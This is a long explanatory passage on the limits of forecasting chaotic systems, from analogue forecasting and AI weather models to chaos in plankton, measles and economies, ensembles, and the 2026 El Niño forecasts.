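For Lorenz's three equations, it is easy to find a past state that matches the current one even to within 1%. For a system whose attractor has dimension D = 20, finding a match within 10% would require two snapshots a day for about ten million times the age of the universe.

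Popovich (2026), in *Contraction versus Recurrence*, measured the wait for a match on the Lorenz attractor. A match within 0.2 standard deviations took 222 steps on average, one within 0.1 took 607, and one within 0.05 took 1,636. Each halving of the distance multiplied the wait by about 2.7, while the formula predicts 4.1. A separate test at smaller distances gave exponents of about 1.8 and 1.96, closer to the theoretical 2.05. Popovich attributes the remaining gap mainly to the limited length of the run.

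The difficulty of finding a good analogue in past records depends more on the dimension of the system's attractor than on the number of variables. *The prediction of future from the past* tests the ring of sites that Lorenz and Emanuel used for their observation experiments, with weaker forcing. Good analogues were much easier to find with 21 sites than with 20, because at that setting the larger system happened to have the lower-dimensional attractor. Chaos isn't the obstacle either, since a long chain of connected springs moves quite regularly but takes just as impossibly long to return to an earlier state.

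High dimension also explains why Lorenz's analogues were all about equally mediocre. Platzer and colleagues show that the distance to the k-th best match grows as k^(1/D), where D is the dimension. With two dimensions, the 40th best match is about six times as far away as the best one. With 20 dimensions, it is only about 1.2 times as far away, so even when the best match is poor, many others are nearly as close.

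### Where the figure of 10³⁰ years comes from

In 1994, the meteorologist Huug van den Dool calculated how large an archive would have to be for a 95% chance of containing a good match. Let α be the probability that two random states agree closely enough in one independent number. They agree in all D numbers with probability α^D, so an archive of N independent maps contains no match with probability (1 − α^D)^N. Setting this to 5% gives

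N ≈ 3/α^D

Van den Dool estimated that it would take about 10³⁰ years of records to find two weather maps of the Northern Hemisphere that match to within observational error.

Lorenz's search shows why the archive would have to be so large. His 140 years of maps would contain about 400 million comparable pairs, and he expected the closest pair to differ by half the average difference. If a map depends on D independent numbers, and halving the distance makes a match 2^D times rarer, D is a little under 30. If, for illustration, D is 30 and each number agrees by chance one time in 12, the archive would need 3 × 12³⁰, or about 7 × 10³², maps. Collecting them at two a day would take roughly 10³⁰ years. With only three independent numbers, the archive would need about 5,200 maps, or seven years.

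Good matches are therefore much easier to find for small regions. According to the American Meteorological Society's Glossary of Meteorology, matches to within observation error are unlikely except for a single variable within a radius of about 1,000 kilometres, or with at most three degrees of freedom. A small region is enough for a short forecast because distant weather has no time to arrive. In 1989, Van den Dool used this to forecast the 500-hectopascal height over West Virginia 12 hours ahead, matching only the weather within about 900 kilometres. Fifteen years of records nearly always contained an analogue good enough to beat the assumption that nothing would change. Longer forecasts require matching a larger region, and good matches soon become scarce as the region grows.

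With slow systems, the problem is instead a shortage of past examples. *Why Past ENSO Cases Aren't the Key to Predicting the Current Case*, an article on the US government site Climate.gov, says that close matches are hard to find even for a single index of Pacific sea temperature. The well-observed record of El Niño covers only about 60 years.

Tide prediction is the great success of this approach. Physicists had known the equations since Laplace, but irregular coastlines made them impractical to solve. Lord Kelvin and George Darwin instead represented the water level at each harbour as a sum of regular oscillations. They took the periods from astronomy and the size and timing of each oscillation from past records. *The prediction of future from the past* attributes the success to the small number of independent motions that matter. Small eddies can vary in an enormous number of ways, but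 they hardly affect the water level.

### Why 40 years are enough for an AI model

An analogue forecast uses each past state only to predict what follows nearly identical states. A learning method can use the same data to find a rule that also works for states between and beyond those in the record. In the logistic map, matching x to one part in a million takes about a million past values and gives a forecast of about 20 steps. But the rule is a parabola, and someone who knew that could recover it from three exact pairs of successive values. The forecast would still last only about 20 steps if x were known to one part in a million.

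Learners usually know only that the rule is smooth, so they need more than three examples. *Using local dynamics to explain analog forecasting of chaotic systems* describes an intermediate method.

In that 2020 paper, the forecaster finds the 40 past states of Lorenz's three-equation system that are closest to the present one, called analogues, and fits a linear relation between the differences among them and the differences among the states that followed. With a long enough archive, the fit recovers the matrix that governs how small errors grow around the present state.

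Popovich compares how long it takes to find a past state that matches the present one with how long it takes to fit an estimator, which corrects its estimate of the hidden state as new readings arrive. The weights the estimator gives to new readings settled to within one part in a million after 107 steps, while finding a match that close would take about 2 trillion. Popovich acknowledges that this comparison favors the estimator, because the closeness of a match is measured by the distance between two states, not by weights. Popovich also notes that the estimator doesn't lengthen the forecast, because the usual horizon formula applies to any method.

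Hassanzadeh and colleagues use the same distinction to explain how AI weather models can learn from about 40 years of data. Finding a near-copy of the present state would take an estimated 10³⁰ years of records, but a neural network instead learns a smooth rule for the next few hours. This rule can be largely local, because the weather six hours ahead depends mostly on conditions nearby. GraphCast's training period contains fewer than 60,000 six-hourly maps, but each map covers about 160 regions of 1,000 kilometres in radius, so it gives the network many local examples.

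A network can also apply what it learned in one region to similar events in another, which Hassanzadeh and colleagues call "translocation". The training data leave out the finest scales, so the network doesn't have to learn the many ways small eddies and single clouds can vary. Nobody yet knows how much each of these contributes, and there is no theory of how accuracy should improve with more data.

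Past records have not entirely replaced the equations, because the data used to train AI weather models come partly from physics-based models. ERA5 itself depends on one, and Selz and Craig note that Aurora's developers trained it partly on physics-based forecasts and climate simulations.

### How far ahead can a learned model see?

Simulated systems allow a cleaner test because researchers know the equations and the Lyapunov exponent. In 2018, Jaideep Pathak and colleagues at the University of Maryland forecast solutions of the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, which describes an unsteady flame front, without giving their program the equation. They used reservoir computing, which fits only the output weights of a large network to the data and leaves its random connections fixed. The forecasts stayed close to the true solution for about eight Lyapunov times.

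An error grows about 3,000-fold in eight Lyapunov times, since e⁸ ≈ 2,980. By the horizon formula, the starting error and the flaws in the learned rule together were therefore equivalent to an initial error of about 1/3,000 of the tolerance. For long flame fronts, the team gave each short stretch its own reservoir, which received data only from that stretch and its neighbours. This made the method practical for attractors of very high dimension, where searching for analogues of the whole front would be hopeless.

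In 2023, William Gilpin of the University of Texas at Austin compared 24 forecasting methods on 135 low-dimensional chaotic systems. The best were large general-purpose networks, which stayed accurate for up to two dozen Lyapunov times. Over that span, an error growing at the average rate becomes 26 billion times larger. At that rate, rounding error alone limits forecasts to about 16 Lyapunov times with 32-bit numbers and about 37 with 64-bit numbers. A forecast of two dozen Lyapunov times therefore needs either extremely precise data and rules or a stretch in which errors grow more slowly than average. Noise-free simulations can supply data that precise, but weather instruments cannot.

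With these methods, researchers trained a new model for each system. In 2025, Gilpin's group introduced Panda, a network pretrained on about 20,000 simulated chaotic systems, which can forecast an unfamiliar system from a short sample of its past. Such a model has already learned how chaotic systems usually behave, so it needs less data from the one it forecasts.

Yuanzhao Zhang and Gilpin showed in 2025 that pretrained general-purpose time-series models often use a simpler method. They search the sample for a stretch that resembles the latest values and repeat what came next. A short program that did only this forecast chaotic systems more accurately than the large models, with a tiny fraction of the computation. This is analogue forecasting again, and its accuracy improves as the sample gets longer, at a rate that depends on the attractor's dimension.

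### What the archive leaves out

A record contains only states the system has visited. Hassanzadeh and colleagues list unprecedented extremes, or "gray swans", among the known failures of AI weather models. They also cite work by Zhongwei Zhang and colleagues in which physics-based models forecast record-breaking extremes better than AI models did.

In 2025, Y. Qiang Sun and colleagues tested whether the neural network FourCastNet could forecast storms stronger than any in its training data. They removed all tropical cyclones of categories 3 to 5 from the data and retrained the network, which then could not forecast category 5 storms, the strongest kind. When they removed the strong storms from only one ocean basin, the network kept some ability to forecast them there because its training data still included similar storms from other basins. Records from other regions can therefore help fill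 a gap in one region's history, but not when the whole archive lacks strong storms.

Records also lose value when the rules change. In the logistic map, for example, a long record made at r = 3.82 does not directly show the repeating cycle at r = 3.83. Waiting for a longer record makes this problem worse, because the climate would change within a tiny fraction of 10³⁰ years.

Slow changes in climate do little harm to short weather forecasts. GraphCast forecast the weather of 2020 well, although its training data ended years earlier. Projections of a climate with much more carbon dioxide are riskier because such a climate lies outside the modern record. Hassanzadeh and colleagues point to simplified learned models that failed to reproduce a system's response to outside forcing when their data lacked some of the system's variables. Physical equations can be run for conditions that have never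 occurred, but the accuracy of the results depends on the accuracy of the equations.

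## Are populations, epidemics and economies chaotic?

Some populations of plankton and insects are probably chaotic, and so were measles epidemics in many American cities before vaccination. Economists have found no convincing evidence of simple chaos in economic data. These conclusions are less certain than those for the weather or the planets, because nobody has reliable equations for an ecosystem or an economy. Researchers have to look for chaos in the records instead, which are short and noisy.

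### Telling chaos from noise

The logistic map at r = 4 shows how alike chaos and noise can look. Each value has zero correlation with the next, so a test that detects only linear relationships would classify the series as random. But a simple rule produces the series, so if each value is plotted against the next, the points fall exactly on a parabola instead of forming the shapeless cloud that random numbers would produce.

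If the ups and downs of a population, epidemic or economy come from low-dimensional chaos, in which only a few independent quantities vary, a forecaster who learns the rule can make good short forecasts, though long ones fail. If they come from random shocks, no rule can predict the next shock. Chaos in hundreds of variables is nearly as hard to forecast in practice, because a short record holds too little information to learn the rule.

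Changes in real populations usually depend on both fixed rules and random shocks. For example, a cold winter kills animals at random, and competition for food then amplifies or damps the effect. Ellner, Gallant and Theiler, in *Detecting nonlinearity and chaos in epidemic data*, therefore define chaos in a way that allows for noise. Under their definition, a system is chaotic if two copies that start in slightly different states and receive the same shocks still separate exponentially.

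### The main tests

Most records follow a single quantity, such as the number of voles each year, although the full state also includes food, predators and disease. In 1981, the mathematician Floris Takens proved that past values can stand in for the missing variables. One photograph of a pendulum doesn't show which way it is swinging, but two in quick succession do. In the same way, researchers replace each value x(t) with a list

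(x(t), x(t − τ), x(t − 2τ), …, x(t − (m − 1)τ))

where τ is a fixed delay and m is the length of the list. If m is more than twice the attractor's dimension, the lists generally trace out a distorted copy of the attractor with the same dimension and Lyapunov exponents. The theorem assumes an endless record without noise.

Peter Grassberger and Itamar Procaccia introduced a way to measure the dimension of this copy in 1983. They calculate the fraction C(r) of pairs of points closer together than r. At small r, C(r) grows as r^D, where D is the correlation dimension. As the lists get longer, the estimate of D levels off for low-dimensional chaos but keeps rising for purely random numbers. However, *Distinguishing between low-dimensional dynamics and randomness in measured time series* (Provenzale, Smith and colleagues, 1992) discusses random processes that also give a finite dimension.

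Estimates of the Lyapunov exponent have a similar weakness. The direct method finds pairs of similar states in the record and measures how fast they separate, but noise separates them too. The Jacobian method fits a smooth rule to the data, then uses the rule's slopes to calculate how a small error would grow. Rogers, Johnson and Munch tested both methods in *Chaos is not rare in natural ecosystems* (2022), using simulated records about as short and noisy as real ones. The direct method wrongly classified 66% of the non-chaotic series as chaotic, compared with 4% for the Jacobian method, although the Jacobian method missed 29% of the chaotic series.

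A third approach is to measure how forecast skill changes with lead time. Sugihara and May (1990), in *Nonlinear forecasting as a way of distinguishing chaos from measurement error*, did this with analogue forecasts. Skill falls as the lead time grows in a chaotic system, but stays about the same for a regular cycle with random measurement errors. However, shocks that carry over from one step to the next also make skill fall. Tsonis and Elsner (1992), in *Nonlinear prediction as a way of distinguishing chaos from random fractal sequences*, suggested checking how the errors grow, since they grow exponentially in chaos but only as a power of the lead time with such shocks.

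Two other tests check only whether a linear process with random shocks could explain the record. In the surrogate-data test, researchers break the record into waves of different frequencies, shift the waves at random and add them up again. The result, called a surrogate, has the same linear correlations as the original but no other structure. If the real record differs clearly from hundreds of surrogates, researchers can rule out such a linear process.

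William Brock, Davis Dechert and José Scheinkman devised the BDS test for economics in 1987. If successive values are independent, the chance that two stretches of m values match within r at every step is the chance for single values multiplied by itself m times:

C_m(r) = C_1(r)^m

If values are independent and half of all single values match, a quarter of all pairs of successive values should match. A much larger fraction shows that the values depend on one another. That dependence could be linear, random but nonlinear, or chaotic, so economists usually remove the linear part before testing. Neither this test nor the surrogate test can establish chaos by itself.

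### What a century of monthly data can show

In 1992, Jean-Pierre Eckmann and David Ruelle calculated how much data these methods need. A record of N points contains about N²/2 pairs. To estimate the dimension D, researchers need some pairs that are close compared with the size of the attractor, say within a tenth of it. By the same scaling as for analogues, about one pair in 10^D is that close. There will be at least one only if N²/2 is larger than 10^D, so roughly

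N > 10^(D/2)

Direct estimates of the Lyapunov exponent need N > 10^D, because each state has to have its own close match.

| Record | Points | Highest measurable dimension | Highest dimension for a direct Lyapunov estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 years of annual counts | 30 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| 40 years of quarterly data | 160 | 4.4 | 2.2 |
| A century of monthly data | 1,200 | 6.2 | 3.1 |
| A century of daily data | 36,500 | 9.1 | 4.6 |

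A century of monthly data therefore can't reveal an attractor with more than about six dimensions. An estimate close to six would not be evidence of chaos, because the method can hardly give a higher number from so few points. This limit assumes clean data, and noisy data require more points.

Fitting a smooth rule can take less data, for the same reason that AI models need shorter records than analogue forecasters. *Spatio-temporal pattern formation of living organisms at the edge of chaos*, a laboratory study from 2025, notes that estimating a Lyapunov exponent precisely takes 10,000 or more data points but finding its sign takes fewer, so it reports only whether the exponent is positive. A general test for telling chaos from noise remains a research problem, and *Learning a quantitative criterion for distinguishing chaos from noise* (2026) is a recent attempt.

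### Beetles and plankton

Robert May showed in the 1970s that simple rules for population growth, including the logistic map, can produce chaos. Few real populations seemed to behave this way, and according to Quanta Magazine (2022), theories of chaotic ecosystems had fallen out of fashion by the mid-1990s. The best evidence since then has come from laboratories, where researchers can keep conditions constant.

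In 1997, Robert Costantino and colleagues published an experiment with flour beetles, which eat their own eggs and pupae. Their model follows the numbers of larvae L, pupae P and adults A in steps of two weeks:

L(t+1) = bA exp(−c₁L − c₂A)

P(t+1) = (1 − μ₁)L

A(t+1) = P exp(−c₃A) + (1 − μ₂)A

Here b is the number of larvae each adult would produce without cannibalism, and μ₁ and μ₂ are death rates. The exponential terms give the chance that an egg or pupa escapes being eaten. With an adult death rate of 96% per step, the model predicted that increasing c₃ would turn steady numbers into cycles, then chaos, and finally a cycle of three values.

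The team tested this with 24 cultures over 80 weeks, adding or removing adults at each census to set the death rate and c₃. The population counts scattered around the attractors that the model predicted, including the chaotic ones. Forty censuses would be far too few to discover chaos from scratch, but they were enough to check a prediction of where it should appear. The experiment shows only that beetle populations can be chaotic, since the unmanipulated cultures settled towards steady numbers.

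Animals also come in whole numbers, so a bounded population has only a finite number of possible counts, as Henson, Costantino and colleagues point out in *Lattice Effects Observed in Chaotic Dynamics of Experimental Populations*. A deterministic model that uses whole numbers must eventually return to an earlier state and then repeat the same cycle. Exact chaos in a small population is therefore an idealisation.

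Benincà, Huisman and colleagues (2008), in *Chaos in a long-term experiment with a plankton community*, analysed a much more complicated system, a Baltic Sea food web kept in a 90-litre laboratory tank. Twice-weekly counts over 2,319 days gave 690 data points for each group of organisms. The groups' abundances varied over several orders of magnitude even though light and temperature were held constant.

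The team trained neural networks to forecast each group. Forecasts a few days ahead explained 70 to 90% of the variation for most groups, but forecasts 15 to 30 days ahead had lost most of this skill. The direct method gave a Lyapunov exponent of about 0.057 per day, and the values were similar for every group it could be applied to. The model-based method gave 0.04, with a lower confidence limit of 0.03, so noise alone probably doesn't explain the result.

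An error growing at 0.057 per day increases only two- to sixfold in 15 to 30 days. The forecasts failed so soon because their errors were already large at the start, so the horizon of a few weeks is a practical limit rather than an intrinsic one. By the usual horizon formula, reducing those initial errors tenfold would add about 40 days, although that would require a better model as well as better counts.

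Other experiments support this picture. *Chaos theory discloses triggers and drivers of plankton dynamics in stable environment* (Telesh, Schubert and colleagues, 2019) reports signs of chaos in a year-long plankton experiment with several replicate tanks. *Differences in initial abundances reveal divergent dynamic structures in Gause's predator–prey experiments* reanalyses classic cultures of one predator and one prey. Replicates that started with similar numbers come close to an identical-twin experiment with living organisms, and many of them diverged quickly. But random births and deaths also push replicates apart, and the reanalysis finds that both noise and chaos made the cultures harder to predict.

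### How common is chaos in the wild?

Earlier surveys of wild populations found very little chaos. One from 2007 classified only 1 of 634 time series as chaotic. Rogers and colleagues suspected that the method was the reason, because most surveys had fitted models in which next year's population depends only on this year's. Such models treat the effects of predators, food and weather as noise.

The Jacobian method classified 34% of 172 series, each with 30 to 197 observations, as chaotic when it could use several past values. The figure fell to 10% when it could use only one past value, and to 6% or less with the older surveys' formulas. The choice of model therefore explains much of the disagreement.

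| Group | Share of series classified as chaotic |
|---|---|
| Phytoplankton | 81% |
| Zooplankton | 77% |
| Insects | 43% |
| Bony fishes | 29% |
| Birds | 18% |
| Mammals | 16% |

If the error rates from the simulations also hold for real data, the true share in this collection is higher. Subtracting the expected 4% of false alarms and allowing for the 29% of missed cases gives

(0.34 − 0.04)/(0.71 − 0.04) ≈ 45%

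The result has other weaknesses. Nearly all the plankton series came from one place, so they may not be independent. When Rogers and colleagues counted locations instead of series, 21% were chaotic. Also, a positive exponent in a short record shows that errors grew during that period, but it doesn't establish that the population is chaotic in the long run.

The chaotic series were slightly easier to predict one step ahead than the others, as one would expect if a rule produces much of their variation. The Lyapunov exponent fell with body mass as M^(−1/6), so a species a million times heavier than another would have an exponent about ten times smaller. Its population could be forecast about ten times further ahead with the same relative accuracy.

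Whether populations are chaotic is still disputed. Lindström (2026), in *Ecological systems in a modeling perspective*, asks whether population counts can confirm nonlinearity, since even exceptionally long records have only a few hundred points and chance births and deaths in any finite population add noise. *A minimal generalized Lotka-Volterra model links microbiome association diversity* (2026) proposes that microbial communities are stable but close to the transition to chaos. Near that transition, random shocks die away slowly and can produce large fluctuations without chaos.

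### The measles debate

Measles records were better than those for most animal populations, because doctors in many cities reported cases for decades. In the 1980s, William Schaffer and Mark Kot argued that childhood epidemics were chaotic. The commentary *Repellors attract attention* reports that almost everyone agreed measles had a positive Lyapunov exponent, while most thought chickenpox did not.

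Ellner and colleagues showed that these tests can mistake the effect of the seasons for chaos. Two similar case counts from different times of year will be followed by different numbers simply because schools open or close. When they fitted models to monthly measles data from Baltimore, New York, Detroit and Copenhagen, all four exponents were positive, but they became negative once the models included the time of year.

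Ellner and colleagues' surrogate tests found nonlinearity in 10 of 12 measles series, compared with 3 of 10 for mumps, rubella and chickenpox. They used eight test statistics per series, so a few positive results could occur by chance, but not 10 of 12. They concluded that measles was nonlinear and close to the border of chaos. In Copenhagen, small errors grew in some years and shrank in others.

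Dalziel, Bjørnstad and colleagues (2016), in *Persistent Chaos of Measles Epidemics in the Prevaccination United States*, reopened the case with a model of how the disease spreads. In steps of two weeks, it follows the number of infected people I and the number who can still catch measles, S:

I(t+1) = β(t) I(t)^α S(t)/N(t)

S(t+1) = S(t) + B(t) − I(t+1)

N is the population, B is the number of births and β is a transmission rate that changes with the season. The exponent α, which the team set to 0.975, allows for uneven mixing between people.

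The team fitted the model to 40 American cities from 1920 to 1940 and 40 cities in England and Wales from 1944 to 1964. Every British city had a negative Lyapunov exponent, and most American cities had a positive one. The main cause of the difference was a longer summer period of low transmission in the United States, perhaps because of longer school holidays, though the team had no records of holiday dates to check this.

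The model could reproduce 20 years of measles epidemics in a British city from a rough estimate of how many people were susceptible at the start, but for an American city, a slight change in that estimate led to quite different epidemics. This was true even of New York, where measles mostly peaked every second year.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. An exponent close to zero can change sign with a small change in the model, and the mechanistic model uses data on births and the number of susceptible people, which the earlier tests left out. But the mechanistic model's exponents describe its fitted equations, so they are only as reliable as those equations. The evidence for chaos is good for American cities in that period, but it doesn't show that measles is chaotic everywhere.

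### How far ahead can anyone forecast an outbreak?

Scarpino and Petri (2019), in *On the predictability of infectious disease outbreaks*, avoided the question of chaos and measured how regular the case counts were. They used permutation entropy, which depends only on the order of neighbouring values. Three successive weeks can have six possible orders, such as rising throughout or peaking in the middle. If p_i is the share of stretches with order i, and each stretch has d values, then

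H = −Σ p_i ln p_i / ln(d!)

and the predictability is 1 − H. It is 0 if all orders are equally common, as in pure noise, and 1 if the same order always recurs.

Scarpino and Petri measured the regularity of weekly reports of nine diseases from US states, covering more than 25 years. Most diseases were regular enough to forecast over a single outbreak, but predictability fell for every disease over longer periods. Short records can look regular because they contain few patterns, and the researchers tried to correct for this.

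Their explanation is that the rules themselves change as people gain immunity, alter their contacts or receive vaccines. Measles cases became less predictable after vaccination began, and the drop in case numbers can't explain this because permutation entropy ignores the size of the counts. More data usually improves forecasts of a chaotic system whose rules are fixed, but a longer epidemic record may therefore mix data from periods with different rules.

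The practical horizon is thus roughly the current outbreak, often months. The entropy doesn't convert directly into a lead time. Part of the limit comes from poor data. *Predictability limit of partially observed systems* finds that recording only some cases makes the same epidemics look less predictable, so better reporting should help.

### Why economists gave up on simple chaos

In the 1980s, some economists hoped that chaos could explain business cycles and share prices without random shocks. They built simple models of growth and markets that became chaotic at certain settings. Ruelle (1994), in *Where Can One Hope to Profitably Apply the Ideas of Chaos?*, warned that finding chaos in such a model is probably of little interest, because the model's detailed behaviour may have nothing to do with the real economy.

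The evidence from economic data also proved unreliable. In 1988, William Barnett and Ping Chen reported low-dimensional chaos in measures of the US money supply. Two years later, James Ramsey, Chera Sayers and Philip Rothman reanalysed those data and other economic series, allowing for the short records, and found almost no sign of chaos. In 1989, Scheinkman and Blake LeBaron estimated a dimension of about six for some 1,200 weekly returns on US shares, but that is also the highest dimension a record of this length can reveal.

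Using the BDS test, economists strongly rejected the idea that share returns and exchange-rate changes are independent over time, even after removing linear correlations. In 1991, David Hsieh traced most of the dependence in share returns to changing volatility. Large price movements tend to follow large ones, in either direction, so a forecaster can estimate how much prices will move next week, but not whether they will rise or fall.

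These results rule out strong, simple chaos more convincingly than chaos in general. An economy could be chaotic in hundreds of dimensions, and this could not be told apart from noise using any existing record. The distinction would matter little to a forecaster, because neither high-dimensional chaos nor noise allows the accurate short-term forecasts that made low-dimensional chaos attractive.

### When people react to the forecast

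Apart from any chaos, economies and epidemics are also hard to forecast because people change their plans when they hear a forecast, which can change the outcome. A weather forecast doesn't alter a storm's course, but a forecast that a bank will fail can cause the run that ruins it, and a warning of an epidemic can prevent it by persuading people to stay at home.

A public forecast can still be right if the forecaster allows for the reaction. Suppose 1,000 cars would use a road if nobody published a forecast, and every 100 cars in the forecast keep 50 away. If F is the forecast, the number that arrive is

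A = 1,000 − 0.5F

A forecast of 1,000 cars is badly wrong because only 500 arrive, but a forecast of 667 is correct. In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani proved that some forecast will still be correct after people react to it, provided the outcome stays within fixed limits and changes smoothly with the forecast. Finding that forecast requires knowing how people will respond, which more precise measurements of today's economy don't reveal. Their response can also change as they learn how much to trust the forecaster.

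In financial markets, traders' reactions to forecasts remove most of the predictability. If traders believe a forecast that a share will rise tomorrow, they buy the share today, and its price rises at once. The difficulty of predicting share prices therefore does not prove that the economy behind them is random or chaotic. A trader with a better forecast can profit from it, but only until others learn of it or the trader's own purchases move the price.

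## What can be predicted beyond the horizon?

Forecasters can predict the statistics of the weather much further ahead than they can predict the weather on a given day. Nobody can forecast the temperature in Paris on 15 January next year, but January will almost certainly be colder than July there. Forecasters use these statistics to project how the climate responds to outside changes and to estimate the odds of a warm or wet spell weeks or months ahead.

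### Two kinds of prediction

Lorenz (1975), in *Climatic Predictability*, distinguished two kinds of prediction. A prediction of the first kind starts from the present and follows events in order. Lorenz applied the term to averages, such as whether next winter will be colder than normal, but meteorologists now use it for any forecast that depends on the starting state, including tomorrow's weather. A prediction of the second kind compares weather statistics under different outside conditions, such as today's level of carbon dioxide and twice that level.

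A prediction of the second kind is conditional. It can give the effect of doubled carbon dioxide, for example, without predicting that the doubling will happen. Most climate projections are of this kind. Lorenz pointed out that people would rather know how the next century will differ from this one. That difference also depends on the present state, because the climate varies even when outside conditions stay the same.

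### Why averages survive chaos

The attractor of Lorenz's three equations has two lobes, one for each direction in which the fluid can turn over. *Weather, Climate and the Nature of Predictability* uses it to illustrate forecasts that depend on the starting state. Two runs from almost the same state soon end up in different lobes. But over a long period, each run spends half its time in each lobe, and the variable Z averages about 23.5 in both runs at the standard setting, r = 28.

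Some relations between the averages follow directly from the equations. The third one is dZ/dt = XY − bZ. Over a long time T, the average of dZ/dt is (Z(T) − Z(0))/T, which shrinks to zero because Z stays within fixed bounds. Writing ⟨ ⟩ for a long-run average, this gives ⟨XY⟩ = b⟨Z⟩. Multiplying the first equation by X and averaging in the same way gives ⟨X²⟩ = ⟨XY⟩, so

⟨X²⟩ = b⟨Z⟩

With b = 8/3 and ⟨Z⟩ = 23.5, the typical size of X is √63, or about 7.9, whatever the starting state.

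Estimates of a chaotic system's averages improve as the run gets longer, even though the error in a forecast of its path grows. Widely separated stretches of the run are almost independent, so averaging more of them reduces the random error. If r in the Lorenz system rises from 28 to 30, the average of Z rises by about 2 in any long run, although nobody can predict which lobe the system will be in at a distant moment. Climate projections therefore don't contradict the two-week limit on weather forecasts. They depend much less on the starting state, but errors in the model can still ruin them.

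### How an ensemble rescues a failed forecast

Palmer (2006), in *Predictability of Weather and Climate*, treats both kinds of prediction as calculating how a probability distribution changes over time. For a weather forecast, the distribution starts narrow and widens until it matches the usual range for the season. An ensemble approximates this distribution with a few dozen model runs.

A simple calculation shows why this helps. Let σ² be the variance of the weather around its seasonal norm, and ρ the correlation between a single forecast and the outcome. If the forecast varies as much as real weather does, the average squared errors are

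- single forecast: 2σ²(1 − ρ)
- seasonal norm: σ²
- mean of a large, reliable ensemble: σ²(1 − ρ)

A single forecast is worse than the seasonal norm once ρ falls below 0.5. At ρ = 0.2, its squared error is 1.6σ², while the ensemble mean's is 0.8σ². The ensemble mean does better because averaging removes the unpredictable details, which differ from run to run, and keeps what the runs share.

The ensemble also provides probabilities. If 35 of 50 runs are warmer than normal, the raw probability of warmer-than-normal weather is 70%. The probabilities are calibrated if events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. To correct biases, forecasters run the same model from many past dates and compare the results with what happened.

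In *The Forecast Skill Horizon*, Buizza and Leutbecher (2015) measured how long such probabilities remain better than the long-run odds. They took 107 of ECMWF's 32-day ensemble forecasts from July 2012 to July 2013 and corrected their average bias using forecasts for the previous 20 years. They compared each ensemble with 100 sequences of real weather from the same season in past years. They defined the horizon as the lead time at which the forecast's advantage stopped being statistically significant.

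For the weather at a particular place and time, the horizon was 16 to 23 days, depending on the variable and region. Averaging over time extended the horizon by about half a day for each day in the average. The height of the 500-hectopascal level in the Northern Hemisphere was predictable for about three weeks, and its eight-day average for 26 days.

These horizons are longer than two weeks partly because the test counts any detectable skill rather than requiring an anomaly correlation of 0.6. Single forecasts of the 500-hectopascal height also showed skill for 17 days in the Northern Hemisphere and 21.5 in the Southern, but they were compared with a randomly chosen past state, which is easier to beat than the full range of past weather. The ensemble's horizon was clearly longer than that of the single forecasts only in the Northern Hemisphere.

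### What the atmosphere's slower neighbours add

Lorenz wrote that long forecasts depend on how slowly large errors approach their limit, not on how fast small errors grow. The ocean changes more slowly than the air above it. If a warm patch of sea makes rain more likely, forecasters can predict that higher chance of rain for as long as they can predict the warm patch.

El Niño, a warming of the equatorial Pacific that returns every few years, has the largest effect on seasonal forecasts. The Madden–Julian oscillation, which acts over weeks, is a region of heavy cloud and rain that moves eastwards around the tropics, usually in one to two months, and shifts where tropical cyclones form. AIFS-SUBS, ECMWF's experimental six-week AI system, predicted the oscillation's cloud pattern with a correlation above 0.5 for 33 days, compared with 25 days for the physics-based system. The test covered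 only 2007 to 2011, a period with few independent episodes.

The stratosphere can affect winter weather for weeks. Strong westerly winds normally circle the Arctic there, but waves from below sometimes disrupt them and the air warms rapidly. In simulations by AIFS-SUBS, a machine-learning model, northern Europe tended to be cold and dry after these warmings, and southern Europe warm and wet. The warmings are hard to predict. In forecasts started on 13 January 2009, half of the AIFS-SUBS runs correctly predicted that the winds would reverse later that month, but none of the physics-based runs did. Climate.us' *Polar vortex takeover over the ENSO blog* (2026) describes a warming in autumn 2026 that models had forecast.

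Soil moisture also provides some memory. Dry ground heats up faster because less of the sun's energy goes into evaporation, so a dry spring can make a hot summer more likely. AI models often leave out soil moisture, as does GenCast, an ensemble model from Google DeepMind. Antonio, Strommen and Christensen (2025), in *Seasonal forecasting using the GenCast probabilistic machine learning model*, found that GenCast had little skill over much of the land even when given the real sea temperatures.

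### How forecasters saw the 2026 El Niño coming

In February 2026, the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the UN's weather agency, saw little sign of an El Niño. Its *El Niño/La Niña Update* (2026) put the probability at 10% for March to May and 40% for May to July. By 20 March, model forecasts were unusually consistent in predicting an El Niño by May, according to WMO's *Global Seasonal Climate Update for April-May-June 2026* (2026).

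In April, NOAA (2026) gave a 61% chance that El Niño would emerge between May and July, and a one-in-four chance that it would become very strong by winter, with the central Pacific at least 2°C warmer than normal. GFDL (2026), a NOAA research laboratory, started many model runs from slightly different states. Chaos spread the runs over a wide range of El Niño strengths, but a moderate-to-strong El Niño by autumn was unusually likely.

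WMO's *El Niño/La Niña Update (November 2026)* (2026) calls the resulting El Niño the strongest since modern records began in 1950. It puts the chance of El Niño conditions at nearly 100% until March 2027 and 80% for March to May. NOAA's *ENSO Diagnostic Discussion* (2026) reports that the central Pacific is 2.5°C warmer than normal but gives only about a 60% chance of a record. NOAA's index averages over three months and measures the Pacific relative to the rest of the tropics.

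NOAA gave a very strong El Niño a one-in-four chance, and one now looks likely. The probability may still have been right, because events given those odds should happen a quarter of the time. Checking whether they do takes decades, since El Niño returns only every few years. Even a correct forecast of the ocean leaves the local weather uncertain. NOAA says the usual effects are more likely this winter but "not guaranteed".

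El Niño forecasts made before or during the northern spring are less reliable, a problem known as the spring predictability barrier. *Explore the Ideology of Deep Learning in ENSO Forecasts* (2026) reports that AI models can predict El Niño more than a year ahead but still do worse for spring months. *LatENSO v1.0* (Panahi and Bracco, 2026) tests a model that summarises the tropical Pacific in 32 numbers. Its overall score over lead times of 1 to 18 months was 0.62, compared with 0.63 to 0.65 for the reference models, a difference that could be due to chance. It seemed better at detecting larger El Niño events 12 to 18 months ahead, but this too was within the statistical uncertainty.

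### How good are forecasts for the third week and beyond?

The best recent test is ECMWF's AI Weather Quest, a competition that began in August 2025. Each week, teams forecast temperature, pressure and rainfall for the third and fourth weeks ahead. They give a probability for each of five categories that were equally common in the past, from unusually low to unusually high. A forecast that gives each category 20% scores 0, and a perfect forecast scores 1.

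Talib, Loegel and colleagues (2026) report in *The AI Weather Quest* that only five models had positive average scores at both lead times in the first autumn, and seven in the following winter. Only one, MicroDuet, was significantly better than ECMWF's physics-based system for every variable. MicroDuet uses machine learning to correct the physics-based ensemble, so it is not a purely AI forecast.

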